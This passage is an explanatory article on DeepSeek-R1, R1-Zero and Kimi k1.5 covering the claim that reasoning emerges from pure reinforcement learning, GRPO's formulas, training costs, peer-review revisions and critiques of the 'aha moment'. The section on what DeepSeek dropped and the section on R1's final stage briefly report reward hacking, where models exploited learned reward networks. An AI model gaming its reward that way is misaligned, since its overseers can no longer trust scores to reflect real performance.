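# DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that reasoning emerges from pure reinforcement learning

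## What DeepSeek and Moonshot claimed, and how they presented it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before answering, and it did about as well on tests of mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the time. Researchers were most interested in a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company described in the same report. According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero had learned to reason at length, check its steps and change its approach by trial and error alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. In the same month another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a report on Kimi k1.5, a model with similar scores that was trained somewhat differently.

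### Terms

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. The result is a **base model**, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. The usual next stage is **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers supplied by people or other models. For mathematics, the examples contain full solutions, so the model learns the steps as well as the answer.

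**Reinforcement learning** (RL) needs no such examples. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A **verifiable reward** is a score from a fixed check, such as a program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against a set of tests. A model's **chain of thought** is the working it writes between question and answer. A verifiable reward does not measure whether that working is sound. **Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

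The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or **AIME**, is a contest for strong US high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking trivial for a program, and the thirty problems of 2024 became a standard yardstick for reasoning models. Developers mostly report **pass@1**, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, DeepSeek sampled k answers to each question, typically between 4 and 64, and averaged:

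$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here p_i is 1 if the i-th answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the test score is the mean over all questions. The same samples can also be scored by majority voting, which takes the most common answer as the model's only answer, or by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

### The claim and its three parts

In September 2024, OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model does better in mathematics, programming and science when it has learned to write a longer chain of thought. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and did not publish the training method. Many outsiders guessed that the method involved something elaborate, such as a search through possible solutions or a second model that grades every step.

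*DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 report, presented R1-Zero as the first open research to confirm that "reasoning capabilities of LLMs can be incentivized purely through RL", without supervised fine-tuning. The claim covers only open research, so OpenAI could have shown this earlier in private. The main evidence was R1-Zero's pass@1 on the thirty AIME problems from 2024, which rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. Majority voting over 64 samples raised the score to 86.7%. The September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures.

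At least three propositions sit inside this claim, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

One claim is that a model needs no human-written reasoning to reach this level. The January wording, "without any supervised data", is too strong if taken literally. Someone had to supply questions with correct answers, and the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from a great deal of human reasoning in its pre-training text. The claim can therefore apply only to the step from the base model to R1-Zero. It does not apply to R1, the model that most people used, because DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of long worked examples before reinforcement learning and on about 800,000 samples later. The obvious way to test the claim is to replicate the result, and examining the pre-training data would also help.

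DeepSeek's researchers also wrote that reflective behaviours, such as re-examining earlier steps and exploring other approaches, "arise spontaneously" as the model interacts with its training environment. This could be wrong even if R1-Zero learned without human solutions. If the base model already writes reflective passages now and then, reinforcement learning may only have made a rare behaviour common. Testing this requires sampling from the base model before reinforcement learning starts.

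The remaining claim is that human examples may limit what a model can discover. It is hard to find in the January text, where the stated objection to supervised data is that it takes a long time to gather. It became prominent in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued there that human exemplars cap the performance of a model that copies them and keep it from better, "non-human-like" ways of reasoning. They gave this as their reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning, and called it a hypothesis.

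DeepSeek's own evidence on whether human examples limit a model's reasoning is mixed. In January the team reported that examples designed "with human priors" had made R1 perform better than R1-Zero. In the figures published in *Nature*, R1-Zero beats the finished R1 on China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.8% to 71.5%. R1 is ahead on the AIME, by 79.8% to 77.9%, and far ahead in competitive programming, with a rating of 2,029 against 1,444. But R1 also had much more training, on many more kinds of material, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human examples.

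### How DeepSeek presented it

*DeepSeek-R1* is exuberant for a technical report. In its best-known passage, an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again to get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

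The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to give a problem more thought by re-evaluating its first approach. They called it an "aha moment" for themselves as well, one that let them witness "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". They admired that the model had worked out strategies by itself when given the right incentives, without being taught how to solve the problem. The passage is a weaker illustration than its fame suggests, because the published extract stops just as the model prepares to square both sides a second time, repeating its earlier route. Readers never see whether the second look improved the answer.

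The January report lists eighteen core contributors, including Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, without describing their individual roles. A later revision of the preprint specifically credits Wang and Guo.

DeepSeek also released the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models it had distilled from R1. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story reprinted in *Scientific American*. The release also mattered for the scientific question because anyone with enough hardware could now examine R1-Zero directly, though DeepSeek kept the training data private.

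### Moonshot's account

RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* dates both companies' models to 20 January 2025. In *KIMI K1.5* (2025), Moonshot's Kimi Team stressed that it had managed without tree search, a separate network to estimate the value of a half-finished answer, or a model to grade individual steps. DeepSeek had dropped the same three from its training. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on the AIME and 96.2 on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Unlike R1, it could also handle images.

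The two accounts differ on the starting point. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned its model on a small set of long chains of thought, which it had generated by prompting and designed to show planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration. R1-Zero had no such preparation. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article comparing the two, credits Kimi k1.5 with devising its own problem-solving strategies after this fine-tuning. That may be true, but a model already trained to imitate examples of reflection cannot be used to test whether reflection appears without them. Kimi k1.5 is good evidence that simple rewards on final answers can bring a model to the level of o1, but of the two models, only R1-Zero provides evidence about the origin of self-checking.

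The teams also explained the importance of their work differently. Moonshot argued that pre-training depends on a limited stock of text, while reinforcement learning lets a model keep improving through its own exploration. DeepSeek wrote of "self-evolution". The Kimi report describes no equivalent of the aha moment, and Moonshot did not release the model's weights. In lecture slides comparing the two, the Chinese instructor ZOMI noted that DeepSeek had released its weights under the permissive MIT licence. ZOMI also complained that DeepSeek's report was clean but hid details, and that Moonshot's was fuller on data preparation but still hard to put into practice.

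### What changed under peer review

R1 seems to have been the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying technical points, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

| | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Guo and colleagues, September 2025 |
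|---|---|---|
| Human data | "without any supervised data" | "minimal reliance on human labelling efforts" |
| Reflection | behaviours "arise spontaneously" | behaviours "seemed to emerge organically" |
| What RL may unlock | "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems" | "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" |
| Mark of the aha moment | the model re-evaluates its first approach | a sudden rise in the word "wait" during reflections |
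| R1-Zero on AIME 2024, pass@1 | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| Comparison drawn for that score | OpenAI's o1 | the average human competitor |

Most of these edits make the claim more modest, and one makes it more useful, because readers can count how often a model writes "wait" but not how often it has an insight. Much of the January version's language remains, including the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning, the aha moment "for us", and the statement that the model "autonomously develops" its strategies.

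The largest change is in the conclusion. The January version ended with a summary of results and a list of plans. In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues wrote that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" (the revised preprint has "possess" for "have"). They added that the way to unlock this potential is to provide hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation is not needed.

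If the potential is already in the base model, then reinforcement learning releases something that pre-training put there, and "emergence" describes what the researchers saw during training more than where the ability came from. But the article's introduction still refers to the emergence of *new* reasoning capabilities, so the text offers support for either reading.

The review also led DeepSeek to add material that was not in the January report. The *Nature* version includes an ethics and safety statement, in which DeepSeek rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concedes that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. The supplement adds tests on new problems, which are relevant to the suspicion that R1 had memorized the old ones.

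### The referees and a critic

Another suspicion was that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have undermined the claim that R1 learned to reason without examples. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that the base model had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-generated text was there. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told the *Nature* reporter that he could not be completely sure the denial was true. But other laboratories' attempts at replication suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without such help, and he thought it was fairly clear by then that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance. Because his judgement is about performance, it supports only the first of the three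 propositions.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also refereed the paper, was more sceptical about what the training teaches. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he described the training as a matter of guesses. If the model makes fifteen attempts at a problem, the correct ones earn the reward and become more likely, but if all fifteen are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already finds the right answer some of the time, and it makes the model more likely to give that answer first.

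People in the Chinese AI industry had made much the same point within a week of the release. On 26 January 2025, Guangmi Li, founder of the firm Shixiang, brought together dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners for a private discussion of DeepSeek. *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025) translates the technical part of the record. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same question, and the participants thought its success depended on a base model good enough to get about one in a dozen attempts right. They still thought it very meaningful that long chains of thought had appeared without fine-tuning. The two views are compatible if the training built on abilities the base model already had.

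Kambhampati's other objection is about the chain of thought. The reward depends on the final answer, so when an attempt succeeds, every token in it gets credit, including the detours and dead ends. He thought it strange to train on outcomes alone "and delude yourself that it learned something about the process". In his view, a "wait" in the text need not correspond to any checking inside the model, and readers who take it for thought are anthropomorphizing. The reward does not guarantee meaningful reflection, but it could still encourage it, since a passage that really did catch errors would lead to more correct answers and so earn more reward over many attempts. Experiments would have to establish whether the model learned to reflect in this way.

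In a criticism published in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and summarised in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher praised DeepSeek's technical work but objected to its lack of transparency. The main text of DeepSeek's article has one sentence on the training data, which says that it came from the internet. The 83-page supplement gives the quantities of mathematics problems and code but not where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them or whether they have bias or copyright problems. The researcher also faulted the safety evaluation for relying on static tests, which real attackers would work around, and the article for not addressing who is responsible for harmful output.

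The complaint about data matters most for the claim about reasoning. R1-Zero may have developed self-checking during reinforcement learning, or its base model may have already learned it from worked solutions in which the writer rechecks and corrects steps. Only DeepSeek knows what was in the base model's training data. The company published samples of its data with the *Nature* article, but samples can't show that the rest contained no such solutions.

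## How R1-Zero, R1 and Kimi k1.5 were trained

### One training step of R1-Zero

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and which DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek had to put each question in a template that an answer would naturally continue. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks and then answers, with the thinking and the answer each in their own pair of tags. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the template leaves out advice about content so that the researchers could observe the model's natural progression. The template still specifies that reasoning comes before the answer, so R1-Zero did not have to learn that it should write out its reasoning, only how much to write and what to include.

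At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. It picked each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 answers differed. A program then gave every answer two rewards of equal weight, one for accuracy and one for format. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final result matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward went to answers that kept the reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

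### From scores to an update

DeepSeek turned these scores into changes to the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or **GRPO**, which judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. If r_i is the reward for answer i in a group of G answers, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If only one of the 16 answers is correct,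 its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem gets much more weight. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The model is adjusted to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

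Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The two versions differ because R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, and by the last of those steps it had already changed 15 times. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ_i beyond a set range, which keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which used nearly the same settings, DeepSeek set ε to 10, where 0.2 is a common choice. At 10, the limit takes effect only when the current model is more than 11 times as likely to produce a successful output as the old one was. DeepSeek found that a tighter limit cut off learning from many tokens and hurt performance, while a looser one risked instability. (The original version of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, which makes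 it lenient towards long wrong answers.)

The last term penalizes drift from a reference model:

$$D_i = s_i - \log s_i - 1$$

Here s_i is the probability of answer i under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited sudden changes, but over the whole run R1-Zero could move far from the base model if doing so increased its reward.

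### Why there is no value model

GRPO is a simplification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek's researchers also thought this prediction was especially hard for long chains of thought, because later steps may revise or contradict earlier ones. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs many answers to each question.

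DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics, using its own 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions partway through a response, was set to the common default of 0.95. When the researchers raised λ to 1, so that the final outcome counted in full, PPO came close to GRPO. This is only one comparison on a small model, but it suggests that GRPO made training less computationally demanding and easier to tune without being essential to the result.

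### The run and its cost

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, its accuracy quickly reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest grades and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%.

After step 8,200 of the run, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Scores and answer lengths both jumped at that point, and the researchers attributed the jump to the new limit. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That description fits the steady growth before step 8,200 better than it fits the jump.

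The published figures for R1-Zero's training data also don't match. DeepSeek reports that the run made 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 questions, given the number of steps and 32 questions per step. But its list of reasoning questions for reinforcement learning, which covers mathematics, programming, science and logic, has fewer than 90,000. The list may describe a different version of the data from the one R1-Zero used.

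The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, a type of Nvidia processor, which comes to roughly 101,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek priced these at $2 each:

| | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the supervised data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The widely quoted $294,000 covers only the cost of renting GPUs for the final runs. It excludes the costs of training the base model and running preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

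Whether the method worked also depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The team saw substantial gains from pure reinforcement learning only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it advised other researchers to start with large models.

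### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided the more obvious design of using a neural network to judge the answers, because a model under heavy training tends to find and exploit flaws in such a network. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. DeepSeek saw it when training a model against a network that scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Retraining the network to keep up would have required more computation and complicated the process.

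Rewarding each step of the reasoning was also difficult. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps by hand. DeepSeek concluded that a model that scores each step was useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

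The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. The model split its answers into parts and explored different continuations, and a value model estimated which were promising. But there are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a board game. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search. The researchers said these failures did not rule out the approaches as ways to produce good reasoning models.

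### How R1 differs from R1-Zero

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

R1's training began with a few thousand "cold-start" examples. R1-Zero generated solutions, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these rewrites as examples to a language model, which rewrote more of the reasoning in the same style, and people checked its output. This was mostly meant to make the product pleasant to use. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers warned that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered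 heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. This concession is important because most users saw R1's chatty self-questioning, and many took it as a sign of thought.

A first stage of reinforcement learning followed, much like R1-Zero's but with an extra reward for staying in one language. This extra reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent but slightly reduced programming performance.

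DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only those with correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, translation and factual questions. It went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these examples. Whatever the first reinforcement learning stage had taught therefore reached the finished R1 through written examples, which makes R1 itself partly a product of distillation.

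The final stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Fixed checks still scored answers to reasoning questions, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. DeepSeek used the learned scores only in the last 400 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

The scores at each stage show what the additions did. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate models.

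| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest training | RL on the base model | cold-start examples | first RL stage | 800,000 examples | final RL stage |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
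| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 is the base model fine-tuned on a few thousand cold-start examples. It follows instructions much better than R1-Zero but scores nearly 19 points lower on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small size of the dataset. Because Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero, the difference is weak evidence about whether human style harms reasoning. It may be more surprising that so few examples raised the base model's score to 59.0.

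Reinforcement learning then restored most of the lost performance in mathematics, and the last stage helped most with general requests. DeepSeek called the last stage's gains in mathematics and code marginal, though the programming rating rose by 283 points. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on GPQA.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot fine-tuned its model before any reinforcement learning, first on ordinary examples and then on the small set of long chains of thought described earlier. It also chose its questions more carefully. According to *KIMI K1.5*, the fine-tuned model attempted each question ten times, and the team used its success rate to measure the question's difficulty. The team removed questions whose answers the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, since a correct guess would earn the reward but teach nothing useful. Training began with easier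 questions and later spent more time on those the model often got wrong.

The policy update, a form of *mirror descent*, resembles GRPO in its effect. At each round i, the aim is to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y, y^*)\big] - \tau\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_i}\big)$$

where r is the reward for answer y to question x with correct answer y*, and the second term penalizes distance from the model as it stood at the start of the round. In practice each answer gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward for that question, along with a penalty on how far its probability has moved. Moonshot did not divide by the standard deviation. With 4 correct answers out of 16, a correct one has a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, and a single correct answer out of 16 gets +0.94, where GRPO would give it +3.87. Rare successes therefore carry less extra weight than in DeepSeek's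 method.

Moonshot also trained without a value model, because the Kimi Team thought that models should learn trial and error from long chains of thought. A value model would penalize a mistaken step even if the model went on to notice the mistake and reach the right answer. A reward for the final answer alone would reinforce the whole sequence, including the recovery, which is the same mechanism that Kambhampati objected to.

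Moonshot's researchers saw context length, the amount of text the model can handle at once, as a main source of improvement. They trained with up to 128,000 tokens and found that performance kept rising as they extended the limit. Generating such long answers is slow, and one very long attempt can hold up the rest. Moonshot addressed this with *partial rollouts*. Each attempt had a token budget per round, and if the budget ran out, the system saved the unfinished text and continued from there in the next round.

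Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 trained under explicit pressure to be brief. Among several answers to one question, each had a length score:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}_i - \text{len}_{min}}{\text{len}_{max} - \text{len}_{min}}$$

A correct answer received this length score on top of its ordinary reward, from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer received the score only if it was negative, so a short wrong answer gained nothing. Because the length score slowed learning at the start, Moonshot introduced it later in the run.

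Moonshot was also more willing to use a learned judge. Mathematical answers can be equivalent without looking alike, and fixed rules miss some of these cases. The team trained two models to compare answers with the reference, one that gave a score directly and one that reasoned first. In a manual check, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%, and Moonshot used the second. Kimi k1.5's reward therefore did not come only from fixed rules, though a judge that compares answers with a known solution has less room for error than one that scores helpfulness.

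Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on the AIME, about the same as R1-Zero and R1. It also reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces and scored 74.9 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. Moonshot then tried to get similar results from shorter answers, which it called "long2short". It averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model with those of a short one, fine-tuned on the shortest correct answer out of eight, trained the model to prefer short correct answers over longer ones, and ran another round of reinforcement learning with more emphasis on keeping answers short. The best short model scored 60.8 on the AIME with about 3,300 tokens per answer, well below the long model's score but far above the 9.3 that DeepSeek measured for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

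### What later models kept

DeepSeek's newer models still use GRPO, but they do not apply it directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, programming, instruction following and agentic tasks. Each specialist first goes through supervised fine-tuning "to establish foundational capabilities" and then through GRPO, with settings close to those of earlier models. DeepSeek has thus kept the supervised stage for models it intends people to use, as it did with R1.

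The final stage has changed more. R1's training ended with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general requests. For V4, DeepSeek replaced this kind of stage with *on-policy distillation*, using more than ten specialist models as teachers. A single student model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. DeepSeek argued that this combines the specialists' skills with less loss of performance than mixed reinforcement learning often causes.

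DeepSeek has also changed its approach to learned judges. V4's training still uses fixed rules and software tests where they work. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with the model itself, which evaluates answers in writing against a set of criteria. DeepSeek trained this judging ability with reinforcement learning as well. V4 also has three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek produced by training with different length penalties and context limits. R1-Zero had no length penalty, so in this respect V4's training is closer to Kimi k1.5's.

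Moonshot moved towards agents earlier. Its July 2025 report, *Kimi K2*, describes several stages of post-training, including a large-scale system for generating synthetic examples of agents at work and a joint stage of reinforcement learning. In that joint stage the model learns by acting in real and simulated environments, so it is no longer limited to questions with a known answer.

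## Where the self-reflection and the longer answers came from

DeepSeek's evidence that reflection arose by itself during training consists of one worked example and two counts of words. The example is the "aha moment" described earlier, in which R1-Zero breaks off partway through an equation and starts again. A reader naturally assumes that the model had noticed a mistake. But the equation it had reached, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, is correct. It factors as

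$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$$

and for a > 1 only one of its roots, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original problem. The remaining work was to factor the equation and discard the false roots. DeepSeek cut the text between the equation and the interruption, so the model may have gone wrong there. As printed, though, the passage is better evidence of what DeepSeek's caption calls an "anthropomorphic tone" than of self-correction.

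### Counting reflective words

For the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, three people each listed words that signal reflection, then merged their lists into one of ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". R1-Zero's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. DeepSeek took this as a sign that reinforcement learning is key to producing long chains of thought.

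The answers were also getting longer. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study of where the word "wait" in reasoning models comes from, that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for the amount of text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the average correct answer to competition problems grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero. An answer eight times as long would contain about eight times as many uses of "but" and "check" even if the model reflected no more often per word. The word counts and answer lengths come from different sets of questions, so they can't be combined exactly, but length alone could account for the whole rise.

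R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it in sharp bursts after step 8,000. Answer length cannot explain this pattern. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

The timing may also reflect the higher length limit that DeepSeek introduced after step 8,200. A model that abandons one approach and starts another needs more tokens to finish, and an answer cut off at the limit earns no accuracy reward. But DeepSeek does not connect the new limit with "wait", and the limit can't be the whole cause, since the word had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier.

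### What the base model already wrote

Researchers had found reflective phrases in the small base models used for replications, but they had not checked R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu's team in Singapore ran it on 500 questions from the MATH dataset, using R1-Zero's template.

The base model's answers already contained self-reflection. One includes "Aha!" at the point where the model finds a way to use a trigonometric identity. Another, about Pascal's triangle, includes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gives the correct formula. A third includes a plan to check for an error. Liu and colleagues found such behaviour in nearly all the base models they tested, which came from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families.

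To count self-reflection, they sampled eight answers to each question at each of ten levels of randomness and looked for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". A phrase counted only if a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged that the answer contained reflection. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. They therefore showed that DeepSeek-V3-Base could write "wait" when changing course, but not how often it did so.

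This rules out the strongest reading of DeepSeek's claim, that reinforcement learning created self-reflection from nothing. Reinforcement learning could still have made self-reflection much more frequent, and Liu's team did find more of it in R1-Zero than in its base model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that appears only occasionally. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. A habit that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have come up about 500 times even if it never became more common, and each time it appeared in a successful answer, the update would have made it a little more likely. DeepSeek's observation that "wait" was nearly absent early in training is consistent with this explanation.

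Liu's team also tested whether reflection made R1-Zero's answers more accurate. They took questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This is limited evidence against reflection, because a model is more likely to stop and check when a solution is going badly. Reflection could improve those answers without making them more accurate than the rest. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison also can't measure whether reflection helped the model explore during training.

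### Why the answers grew longer

DeepSeek presented the growth in R1-Zero's answers as the model learning to spend more time on a problem. Liu's team proposed that part of such growth can come from the training algorithm itself. In the original version of GRPO, the weight on each token of answer i is

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)\; |o_i|}$$

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. Take the earlier example of 16 answers of which 4 are correct. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets a weight of −0.00058, and if it is 10,000 tokens long, each gets only −0.000058. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer ten times less than those of a short one. For correct answers the effect runs the other way, and short ones get the stronger encouragement per token. Over many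 updates, the model learns to be brief when it is right and to ramble when it is wrong.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which leaves the same weighting that Moonshot used for Kimi k1.5.

The team compared the two algorithms on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training behaved similarly. So in these small models, some of the lengthening accompanied real improvement and some was a by-product of the formula. Replacing GRPO with PPO would not necessarily avoid the problem, since the team found the same division by length in five open-source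 PPO programs.

The experiments did not include R1-Zero, so they don't show whether this happened to it. The GRPO formula that DeepSeek published for R1-Zero does not divide by length. If DeepSeek's code followed that formula, this particular bias was absent. The lengths that Liu's team measured show no clear trace of it either. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones in the base model (1,039 characters against 621) and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero (8,206 against 4,965). A bias towards long wrong answers should have increased this ratio, but the comparison is complicated because R1-Zero failed on fewer and harder questions than its base model.

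### Tracing the word "wait"

Kou's team, working mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried to trace the origin of reflection by finding when models began to use the word "wait". In October 2026 they published counts of the word for 120 models working on competition mathematics. They treated it as absent if a model used it less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

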